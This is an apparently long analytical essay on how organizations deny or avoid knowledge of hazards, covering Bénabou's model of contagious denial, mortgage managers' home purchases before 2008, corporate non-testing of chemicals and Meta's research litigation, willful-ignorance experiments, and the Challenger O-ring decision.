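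For both realism and denial to be possible, the taste for hope, s, must also lie in a certain range, which in the example runs from about 0.7 to 1.2. Below that range, the managers face the facts even if they start out in denial. Above it, they don't stay realistic as a group. If s were 1.5, for example, they would always end up in denial together, although any of them would face the facts alone. Within the range, two companies with identical staff and reports can respond in opposite ways, so an institution's denial is poor evidence that its members are unusually prone to wishful thinking.

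This fits Mele's view that people need less evidence for a comfortable belief when being wrong would do them little harm. A manager acting alone loses 2 by wrongly installing a tank. In the group, she loses only 1 from her own mistake, and she will lose another 1 from her colleagues' tanks whatever she believes.

Denial can spread even if the managers don't understand each other's psychology. In the appendices to *Groupthink*, Bénabou describes a simpler version in which people face the same kind of decision many times and just respond to what the others did last time. Denial still spreads, as long as they can see that the others are pressing on and that this makes their own prospects worse.

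### Denial makes the group worse off

In the example, denial lowers each manager's average payoff by 0.42. After a bad report, she gets −1.5 instead of the 0 she would get if everyone were a realist. After a good report, she gets 1.5 instead of 1.8, because she can't be sure the report really was good. Good reports are nine times as common as bad ones, so this doubt accounts for 0.27 of the 0.42.

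Denial also gives the managers less hope on average. A denier always expects 0.7, whereas a realist expects 1 after a good report and 0 after a bad one, for an average of 0.9. Managers who were completely unaware of their habit would avoid the doubt, but they would still lose 0.12 on average. These figures exclude the harm to people who live near the tanks.

### Leaders, worse news and messengers

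In most organizations, some people's mistakes do more damage than others'. A worker may lose his job if the chief executive bets the company on a flawed tank, but she loses little if he works harder on it than he should. Bénabou shows that when this imbalance is large enough, whether the leader faces the facts depends on how much she values feeling hopeful, and the workers follow her into realism or denial. They influence her only in a middle range, where both sides sometimes face bad news and sometimes suppress it. Galeotti explained a leader's influence partly by the advisers' wish to please, but in Bénabou's model a worker may adopt the beliefs of an executive he has never met and who will never know what he thinks.

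A more alarming report may or may not break the denial. If θL falls from −2 to −3 in the example, the gain from joining the deniers falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the manager's own tank would now do more damage. Bad enough news can therefore end the denial. But the effect can reverse if the managers' fates are more closely tied and denial carries a penalty of its own. If α is 0.4, m is 0.95 and θL is −2, a manager whose colleagues are in denial would lose 0.05 by joining them, so the denial can't last. If θL is −3, she would gain 0.05, so the denial can last. The extra damage from her colleagues' tanks makes the truth harder to bear, and this now outweighs the extra damage from her own tank.

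Suppose one manager tries to make the others reread the report. If they have already installed their tanks, she can only replace an expected gain of 0.7 with a certain loss of 2, and they may well punish her for it. If they haven't, they would all be better off if everyone listened. But this takes coordination, because a manager who thinks the others will ignore the warning does better to ignore it too. The others may also suspect her motives if her interests differ from theirs. And if people care enough about hope (s above about 3.1 in the example), they would rather not listen even if they could all agree to change course.

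Before any report arrived, the same managers would have wanted to protect anyone who brought bad news, because they could foresee that denial would leave each of them 0.42 worse off on average. Bénabou uses this to explain why societies adopt free-speech guarantees and whistleblower protections in advance. People gain less from suppressing bad news now if it is likely to resurface later.

### Refusing to read the report, and refusing to act

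Bénabou also considers a case in which people can choose whether to read the report, which is closer to willful ignorance. These people dislike finding out early how an uncertain matter will turn out, and they weigh that dislike against the risk of making a bad decision because they didn't know. They don't forget anything or get pleasure from hope.

Suppose a sound design would bring a manager a payoff of 1. If her colleagues have read the report, they will hold back when the design is flawed, and she will get 0. If they haven't, they will install their tanks anyway, and she will get −3. Reading the report is more frightening in the second case, because she might learn that she will lose 3 and can't prevent it. Ignorance therefore spreads when it adds to other people's risks, and it spreads most readily from those whose ignorance is most dangerous to others. If people's dislike of early news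 is very weak, everyone reads the report, and if it is very strong, nobody does. Both outcomes are possible only if the dislike is moderate.

The managers in denial do too much by continuing to install tanks, but with other dangers, denial leads people to do too little. Bénabou describes a crisis that a group could reduce but not eliminate by acting. If the others do nothing, the crisis will be worse and harder to face, so each member is more tempted to believe that things aren't so bad or that nothing would help. His examples are climate change denial and a threatened ethnic group whose members think it useless to fight back. This case is probably more relevant to a catastrophic risk that calls for expensive precautions.

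### What mortgage managers did with their own money

There is good evidence that people discount bad news about themselves. Bénabou cites two experiments, one by Eil and Rao and the other by Möbius and colleagues, that gave people several rounds of information about how their IQ scores ranked and paid them for accurate estimates of their rank. People responded too weakly to bad news, and some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect a person's intelligence.

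The evidence about whole organizations is thinner. Bénabou acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had formally studied this kind of biased thinking in a firm or market, and he relied on case studies and research into the 2008 financial crisis. He cites Foote and colleagues, who found that banks kept many of the mortgage securities they issued and lost heavily on them. The banks' analysts understood fairly well how falling house prices would affect the securities, but they thought a large fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to fall nationwide.

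The most direct evidence comes from *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, in which Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public records to compare the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities to those of 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law. They chose the managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. If the managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more.

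They did neither. In 2005, near the peak, the managers who already owned homes bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 people, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Only the difference from the analysts is statistically significant. Over the decade, the managers' home trading also did worse than the analysts', relative to keeping the homes they had owned in 2000. Within the mortgage business, people at firms that issued the securities did worse than people at firms that invested in them.

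Bénabou cites a 2012 draft of this study as showing that the managers were slower to sell once prices started falling. The published version instead reports slightly more sales among the managers in 2007–2009, apparently because many who lost their jobs sold their homes. This doesn't affect the main finding, which concerns what the managers did before the crash.

The managers' home purchases are strong evidence that most of them were not secretly expecting a general collapse in house prices. The purchases are weaker evidence of what the managers expected from subprime mortgages, the loans to riskier borrowers, since they were not subprime borrowers themselves. The purchases also don't show that the managers were in denial, because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, someone who weighed all the available information rationally might also have missed the bubble. The study didn't examine whether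 optimism spread from one colleague to another, so it is better evidence for Bénabou's assumption that people believed what they said than for his account of contagion.

### Rival explanations

Groups can ignore a danger without anyone being in denial. The main alternative explanations make different predictions about what members privately believe and what would help.

| Explanation | What members privately believe | What should help |
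|---|---|---|
| Contagious denial | The danger is small, despite the evidence they have seen | Making bad news hard to suppress |
| Herding | The danger is small, because others seem to think so | Pooling everyone's evidence |
| Moral hazard | The danger may be real, but someone else will pay | Making the decision-makers pay |
| Unvoiced doubt | The danger may be real, but it is costly to say so | Asking people anonymously |

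Irving Janis developed his theory of groupthink by comparing American foreign policy decisions, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He found eight symptoms in those that ended badly. Some, like the illusion of invulnerability and collective rationalization, suggest denial. Others, like self-censorship and pressure on dissenters, suggest that people had doubts but kept quiet. A group with these symptoms may therefore need to change its members' beliefs, or it may only need to make it safer for them to speak.

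Later researchers criticized Janis's account of those decisions. Hindsight is also a problem, because remarks that look like rationalization after a failure might look like confidence after a success. Bénabou keeps Janis's idea that cohesive groups are most at risk, but measures cohesion by how much each member's fate depends on the others (1 − α) rather than by how much they like one another. His version is easier to test because an investigator can find out what share of their savings employees hold in company stock and how easily they could leave.

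In herding, people sensibly follow each other because each has only part of the evidence. Suppose several engineers inspect a tank in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the readings behind them. The first two pass the tank. The third gets a worrying reading, but if it is no more reliable than theirs, she is right to think they probably know better. The engineers after her reason in the same way, so nobody sees the worrying readings together. Sharing all the readings would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help managers who are denying a report they have all read.

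Bénabou argues that herding doesn't explain the 2008 crisis well, since the major firms had easy access to most of the important data on debt and defaults. He adds that people in herding experiments tend to rely too much on their own information, so herds are rare and don't last long. His first point is weakened by the fact that two banks can have the same data and still copy each other's interpretation of it.

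Moral hazard is the temptation to take risks when someone else will bear the losses. *Why Housing?* (2012), a Credit Slips blog post, applies a version of this idea to the housing bubble, which it blames on financial intermediaries who exploited other people's lack of information for short-term gain. On this view, the intermediaries may have understood the danger.

Bénabou counters this with examples of people who bore heavy losses themselves. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its stock until the last day, and employees of the energy company Enron had on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in Enron stock, although they could have sold at almost any time. He also notes that NASA managers and financial regulators dismissed risks in much the same way, though they did not stand to make large financial gains. But an executive who expects trouble may still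 keep his shares because selling them would alarm investors. The managers' home purchases are better evidence, since a vice president's purchase of a second home was unlikely to affect anyone's view of the bank.

Denial and moral hazard can occur together. Someone who earns a fee for every loan has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay, and even less if he believes that house prices always rise. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that bad incentives may themselves distort beliefs. Their study counts against the idea that the managers knowingly sold into a coming crash, but it is consistent with the idea that their pay helped to keep them optimistic.

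Unvoiced doubt is the hardest alternative to distinguish from denial, because in both cases nobody objects. People may keep quiet because they fear the boss or don't want to look incompetent. In pluralistic ignorance, they also mistake everyone else's silence for agreement. Bénabou suggests looking at what people do in private. Employees who doubt their company would be expected to sell its stock, but there was little sign of this at Enron and several banks. If silence were the whole problem, leaders would also be expected to welcome confidential warnings, which let them learn the truth without embarrassment. Yet Enron's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, both disregarded private warnings from senior colleagues. These examples show that some leaders wouldn't listen, but not how many people further down had doubts and never mentioned them.

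*Selective Information Sharing and Group Delusion* (Suvorov, van de Ven and Villeval, 2024) reports an experiment in which team members shared good news about their own performance more often than bad news. Their teammates didn't allow enough for what was left out, and the team became overconfident. A member could know her own results were bad and still overrate the team. If this happens in companies too, an investigator who finds honest private notes should not assume that the people who wrote them knew how bad the overall situation was.

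### Rival firms and states

The model's version for investors in a market comes closest to describing rival institutions. After bad news, each investor who keeps buying makes the eventual crash deeper. This makes further buying more costly for the others, but also increases the losses they would have to admit on their existing holdings. Denial spreads when those holdings are large compared with new purchases and are hard to sell. By the same logic, a firm that has already put most of its money into a dangerous technology would find its rivals' recklessness harder to face than a newcomer would.

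Bénabou does not model rival firms or states that could cause a catastrophe affecting all of them. Applying his results to them is an inference, and only some of his assumptions carry over.

Suppose ten states each run laboratories that could accidentally release a deadly pathogen. Each state is exposed to the others' carelessness, cannot move out of danger, and would remove only part of the risk by closing its own laboratories. In the model, denial is contagious under these conditions. If one state runs most of the laboratories, the others might also adopt its attitude, as workers adopt a chief executive's.

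Other assumptions of the model fit states less well. The managers all read the same report, but states may keep their accident records secret, which makes herding and concealment more plausible. The managers can't influence one another's choices, whereas a state that faces the facts can propose a treaty or threaten sanctions, so it has a reason to be realistic that the managers lack. Individual leaders can feel hope and dread, but the model doesn't cover whether their feelings determine what a whole government believes.

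For denial to spread, the loss has to be shared as well. If a disaster would kill outsiders but the company can lose no more than its own value, its owners have less to dread, and moral hazard alone may explain what they do.

Rivals also compete, which the basic model leaves out. If a state would lose its lead by stopping alone but not by stopping together with the others, it has more reason to continue while they do. Bénabou notes that this dependence strengthens the contagion of denial. But it also gives realists a reason to continue. A government that accepts every warning about its laboratories might still keep them open if closing them would remove only a tenth of the danger and give up its whole advantage. Rivals continuing together is therefore weak evidence of denial without some record of how great their leaders privately thought the danger was.

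## Deciding not to investigate a hazard

Strategic non-investigation is an institution's choice not to test for, measure or ask about a hazard because the answer would harm its interests. As a result, there may be no record of how great its leaders thought the danger was. The practice overlaps with willful ignorance, but an institution can also avoid forming suspicions at all by making it a general policy, for example by testing products only when a regulator insists. Some of Bénabou's managers left a report unread because they dreaded the news, but a manager who decides against a test may be thinking only of what other people could do with the result.

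### When knowledge is worth less than nothing

Free information can't hurt someone who decides alone and doesn't mind bad news, because she can always ignore it. But it can hurt an institution if outsiders can discover what the institution knows. A bad test result may oblige a company to warn customers or fix the product. It may also give plaintiffs the evidence they need, and give regulators or employees a reason to demand that the company stop selling the product.

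Suppose the chemical company sells a solvent, and one of its chemists thinks there is a 20% chance that it causes kidney disease in people who use it for years. A conclusive test would cost $5 million. If the solvent is harmful, changing the formula now would cost $100 million and prevent the disease. If the solvent is harmful and the company keeps the formula, users will suffer harm worth $500 million.

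If the company tests the solvent, finds the danger and does nothing, it will owe the full 500, so it would rather change the formula. If it never tests, most victims won't be able to prove what made them ill, and it expects to pay only 50. Its expected costs, in millions, are:

- Testing: 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25
- Not testing: 0.2 × 50 = 10

The company does better by not testing. Even a free test would cost it 20 on average, because it might have to change the formula. If a university offered to run the test for free, the company would gain by paying up to 10 to prevent it.

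If the company would instead owe 500 whether or not it knew of the danger, not testing would cost it 0.2 × 500 = 100. Testing would still cost 25, so the company would test. The chemist's suspicion and the price of the test haven't changed, but ignorance no longer reduces the company's liability. The two choices would cost the same if the liability for an untested solvent were 125.

Ignorance can reduce liability when a hazard acts slowly. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) explains that US courts expected victims to produce research linking a product to their illness, although the manufacturer was better able to do it. A manufacturer that did no research could generally avoid liability, while one with an exemplary testing program gained no reliable immunity. Customers did little to reward testing either, since they tended to assume that products were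 safe and were unlikely to trace a cancer to something they had used decades earlier. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but this doesn't help a victim who cannot show what caused the illness.

Not knowing about a hazard protects a company only as long as outsiders don't know about it either. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies also pay to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) adds that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that plaintiffs would need.

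Requiring companies to publish what they learn about their products' risks can discourage them from investigating. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) shows that firms learn more about these risks when they may keep bad results to themselves. A firm might run a test hoping to advertise a good result, but skip it if it would have to publish a bad one. This effect disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes regardless of what it knew or how careful it was.

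### When the harm is larger than the company

Full liability also fails if the company can't pay. Suppose it would owe 500 for the harm but would go bankrupt after losing 80. In that case, not testing costs it only 0.2 × 80 = 16, so it again prefers not to know.

| The company's position | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance limits liability to 50 | 25 | 10 | Not testing |
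| Liability is 500 either way | 25 | 100 | Testing |
| Liability is 500, but the company can lose only 80 | 25 | 16 | Not testing |

(Strictly, a company with 80 to lose couldn't afford to change the formula either. If trying to do so bankrupted it, testing would cost it 20 on average, which is still more than 16.)

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes this limit for precautions in general. A person with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. In Shavell's model, people with more to lose take more care, and those with very little to lose take none. The problem is less severe if injurers can avoid all liability by taking proper care, but this would encourage testing only if courts counted testing as part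 of proper care.

Insurance could in principle restore the incentive to investigate, because an insurer that had to cover the whole harm would charge much more for an untested product. But a company with few assets has little reason to buy that much cover. In the example, a fair premium for the untested solvent would be 100, but the company expects to lose only 16 without insurance. Insurance can also discourage investigation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, point out that someone who investigates a risk may be reclassified as a higher risk, and show that the information can then have negative value to that person.

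Once the possible harm exceeds everything a company owns, greater harm gives the company no more reason to test. For the company with 80 to lose, not testing costs 16 whether the solvent would do $500 million of harm or $500 billion. Very large companies face the same limit when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a product with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so on these figures alone it would refuse to pay $150 million for a test. A disaster that destroyed a society might also leave no court in which to sue the company.

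These figures leave out the risk that the managers themselves would die in such a disaster. That risk gives them a strong reason to run a test if the result would let them prevent the disaster. But if rival companies might cause the same disaster anyway, the managers are closer to Bénabou's case of people who avoid frightening news because they can do little about it.

### Chemicals that nobody tested

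In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated how much anyone knew about the toxicity of chemicals on the market. Wagner reported the results and judged in 1997 that they were still largely up to date.

| Category | Estimated number of chemicals | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
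| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 78% |
| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 21,752 | 82% |

Some of the missing knowledge could not practically be obtained. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to dose three million animals and compare them with three million others. Wagner distinguishes such questions from "preventable" uncertainty, which a reasonable investment in research would remove. One or two laboratory tests could provide basic screening for many chemicals. A full cancer study cost about $2–4 million in the mid-1990s, which was expensive but affordable for a large manufacturer.

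Wagner concludes that manufacturers were rationally choosing ignorance. The table gives this some support, because the categories with the most information were drugs and pesticides, which companies generally had to test before selling. But the same pattern would appear if companies were just saving money, since testing is expensive and competitors can use the results for free. Some of the ignorance may also have been accidental. Wagner cites a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that dividing design work among departments could lead officials to assume, wrongly, that someone else had tested a product.

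Companies had tested the chemicals made in the largest quantities no more often than the rest. This is harder to explain by cost, since a company could spread the cost of a test over more sales. It fits Wagner's view, because a widely sold chemical would also bring more lawsuits if it proved harmful. Still, the figures can't show why any particular company didn't test. For that, an investigator would need evidence that someone considered a test and rejected it because of what it might reveal.

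### Ways of looking without finding

A company can also investigate in a way that is unlikely to find anything. These methods appeal to companies partly because each could have an innocent explanation.

| Form | What the solvent company does | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| No test | It commissions no study of kidney disease | It has hundreds of products to check |
| A test too weak to find anything | It tests 50 animals when it needs 300 | It underestimated the number needed |
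| A narrow question | It studies skin rashes but not kidneys | Customers have complained only of rashes |
| A study stopped early | It cancels a two-year study after a year | The laboratory made a serious mistake |
| Advice kept oral | The chemist gives her opinion only by telephone | The matter was urgent |

Suppose the solvent causes a kidney tumor in one exposed animal in a hundred, and unexposed animals never get this tumor. If a laboratory exposes 50 animals, there is about a 60 percent chance that none will develop it. With 300 animals, the chance falls to 5 percent. After the smaller study, the company could probably say truthfully that it had looked for tumors and found none. Many of the tests that companies did run were poor. The National Research Council judged 57 of 170 tests on the "other chemicals" inadequate, although it did not claim that anyone had made them weak on purpose.

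Enron is an example of an investigation limited to a narrow question. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) recounts that the company's top executives argued at trial that their ignorance of any fraud should clear them, although they had told its lawyers not to inquire into its accounting practices. An investigation restricted in this way could be accurate about everything it covered and still miss the fraud.

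Stopping a study early can leave a company with a suspicion instead of a finding. The date of the decision is important evidence of motive, especially if managers cancel the study soon after the first bad results. But researchers may also stop because the early results are clear enough to act on, and a company that responds by changing its product's formula hasn't avoided the truth.

Keeping advice oral is different, because the person who hears it still learns about the danger. Speaking rather than writing mainly hides that knowledge from a later court or from colleagues who might otherwise have read the advice.

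Cigarette manufacturers may have agreed with one another not to do certain research. In a 2002 deposition excerpted in SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement*, former Philip Morris scientist William Farone said that colleagues and superiors had described an agreement among manufacturers not to conduct biological research internally on the cigarettes they sold. Such an agreement would make sense if plaintiffs could use one company's findings against all of them. But Farone's account was secondhand, and according to a document from its rival R.J. Reynolds, Philip Morris had been running animal laboratories for years in breach of the "alleged" agreement.

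The agreement Farone described also let companies commission research elsewhere, so they could have followed it without remaining ignorant. In a later racketeering case, a US court found that the major manufacturers had defrauded the public for decades, even though their own research had confirmed that smoking causes disease. They knew enough for their public denials to count as concealment, regardless of what they chose not to study.

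### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

The District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has produced more direct evidence of lawyers intervening in research. The District sued in 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed legal advice about studies of teenagers, then tried to take them back, arguing that the advice was confidential. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court rejected that argument in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025).

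The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing other lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove the parts of studies that showed the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use this material. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk of litigation. In the fourth, researchers recounted legal advice about a presentation they had planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

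Removing a finding would conceal something the company already knew. Blocking a study would stop the company from finding out, and redesigning it could do the same if the new version left out the important question. Changing a presentation might keep executives ignorant of what their own researchers had learned, depending on what the lawyers told the researchers to change.

Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, under which legal advice loses its confidentiality if a client seeks it to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had done so, but expressly left open whether it had acted on the advice. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* includes Meta's response that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". That response doesn't address any studies the lawyers might have prevented.

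The courts have not all ruled the same way. In January 2026, a federal judge in California decided that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July, the District's Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's ruling because it was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had supported Meta in the case. A ruling can pass that test even if the appeals judges have doubts about it.

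The messages are good evidence that Meta had a strategic motive not to investigate, because they link the lawyers' advice to the company's legal risk and Meta did not dispute their accuracy. They are weaker evidence that Meta remained ignorant of anything. To establish that, an investigator would need to show that the advice stopped Meta from carrying out a particular study.

### Experiments with hidden consequences

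Experimenters, unlike courts, can compare people who know the consequences of a choice with similar people who can avoid knowing. The standard experiment is from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007). Each player chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. In one version, an anonymous recipient got $1 if the player chose A and $5 if she chose B. In the other, the recipient's payments were reversed, so A was better for both.

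One group of players knew they were in the version where their interests conflicted, and only 26 percent took the extra dollar. Another group knew only that the two versions were equally likely. These players could click a button for free to find out which version they were in, but 44 percent made their choice without clicking it. This is puzzling if people care only about who gets what, because anyone willing to give up a dollar to help the recipient should want to know whether it would help. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design. In their version, 22 percent of informed players chose selfishly, while 53 percent of those who could remain ignorant did.

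Grossman and van der Weele explain the puzzle by supposing that people want to think well of themselves. In their model, a person's payoff is

a(θW − c) − kI + μ × (her later estimate of θ).

Here a is 1 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't. If she helps, she gives up c and the other person gains W, which may be zero. Her real concern for others is θ, and μ is how much she cares about her self-image. She can give up k to find out whether her help would do any good, and I is 1 if she does. Later she can't directly recall how much she cared about others, so she judges her character by what she did.

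A mildly generous person who finds out that her help is needed must either pay c to help or refuse and conclude that she is completely selfish. If she remains ignorant and doesn't help, she only has to think of herself as one of the less generous people. She may be right to believe that she would have helped if she had known, in which case she avoids the information because it would have moved her to act.

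Grossman and van der Weele tested this idea by varying when players could find out the recipient's payments. Some could look before choosing. Others first had to state what they would do in each version of the game and could look only afterward. Although the information was more useful before the choice, 54 percent of players in the first group remained ignorant, compared with 26 percent in the second. In a separate experiment in Frankfurt, 12 percent of players paid half a euro to avoid finding out, though the sample was small and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 28 percent. The published version, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), again concludes that ignorance serves as an excuse that protects self-image. Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) also found that people would pay for moral ignorance, and that social norms in favor of finding out did little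 to stop them.

The largest review of willful ignorance, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023), is a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when experimenters provided it.

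Results vary widely around the average. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that the share of participants who remained ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies that closely followed the original design. In one experiment, far fewer people remained ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, and fewer still when the information appeared by default. Several studies, including some with Norwegian participants and some involving donations, found no effect. Some people who never click the button are probably inattentive rather than avoiding the information.

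### From a dollar to an institution

These experiments show that people sometimes avoid knowledge even when no lawyer, customer or employer could hold it against them. If company managers behave the same way, making companies liable whether or not they knew of a hazard would not remove every motive for ignorance. The effect of defaults is also relevant, because a company usually remains ignorant of a product's long-term effects unless someone orders a test.

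But the players were deciding alone about a dollar or a few euros, and their choices could cost another person only a few dollars. It isn't clear how they would behave if thousands of lives were at stake. In a company, the scientist who suspects the hazard, the manager who decides against a test and the owners who profit from the product may also be different people. Each may feel less responsible than a player who decides alone.

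The motives may differ as well. Grossman and van der Weele designed their experiments to isolate self-image, and they note that people facing legal scrutiny are likely to care what others think too. Other experiments they cite suggest that ignorance can make someone look better to others, because people judged a selfish choice less harshly when the person making it had chosen not to know its consequences.

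The experiment on timing suggests a way to tell whether a company's managers avoid investigating a hazard to protect their self-image or because they fear liability. If they are mainly protecting their self-image, they should, like the players in the experiment, become more willing to look once they have committed to a decision. If they are worried about lawsuits, they have reason to resist even after the decision, because plaintiffs could still use the results. A company that has withdrawn a product but still blocks a cheap study of its effects is therefore more likely to be worried about liability.

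## How warnings are lost inside an organization

An organization can miss a danger even when nobody has chosen to ignore it. Its engineers run tests and write memos, but the people who could act on them hear a milder version of the warning or nothing at all. The best-documented example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

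Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's two booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that engineers had first raised concerns about this joint more than eight years before the accident.

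### Damage that came to seem normal

In 1977, Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly, although its designers had expected it to close. If the joint opened far enough, the backup ring would lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers didn't think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought it could cause a leak and called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He wrote two memos about the problem, and his branch chief signed them. The Commission found no replies, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

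On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a booster O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The designers had expected no erosion, but nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. After two more rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed in the laboratory, so NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center concluded that erosion was no reason to delay future launches.

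One of NASA's safety checks was probably making damage to the O-rings more common. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by forcing air into it, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Lower pressure made fewer holes, but the putty could then hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure. As it did, the share of flights with ring damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent.

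On a shuttle flight in April 1985, the main O-ring in one booster's nozzle joint never sealed. Hot gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and damaged the backup ring as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. He later testified that the constraint required him to check, before each flight, whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience.

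The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as ordinary. After each safe return, the latest damage became part of NASA's experience, so similar damage on the next flight was no longer a surprise. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. If each flight had a 1 percent chance of disaster, there was still a 79 percent chance that all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster would return safely.

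In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman also objected to how officials described the damage. Erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor at all, because its engineers designed the beam not to crack.

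### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall into the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. This alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah. At the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past the main rings in four joints.

Thiokol had since tested how well a ring could follow the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, a ring has to seal within a fraction of a second.

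That evening the engineers held a telephone conference with managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center. The Presidential Commission reconstructed the call from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that cold made the rubber harder and slower to seal. The managers asked him to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more soot had got through on the cold flight.

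George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that a 53-degree limit might ground the shuttle until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The managers gave way because they couldn't prove that the joint would fail.

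When Thiokol came back on the line, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Later that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the argument about the rings. Aldrich and his superior in Washington both testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and so did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center. Challenger took off the next morning with the rings at about 31°F.

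The managers had looked for a link with temperature, but they compared only the flights with ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. With a few hours' work, everyone on the call could have had this comparison.

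### How the division of work hides a danger

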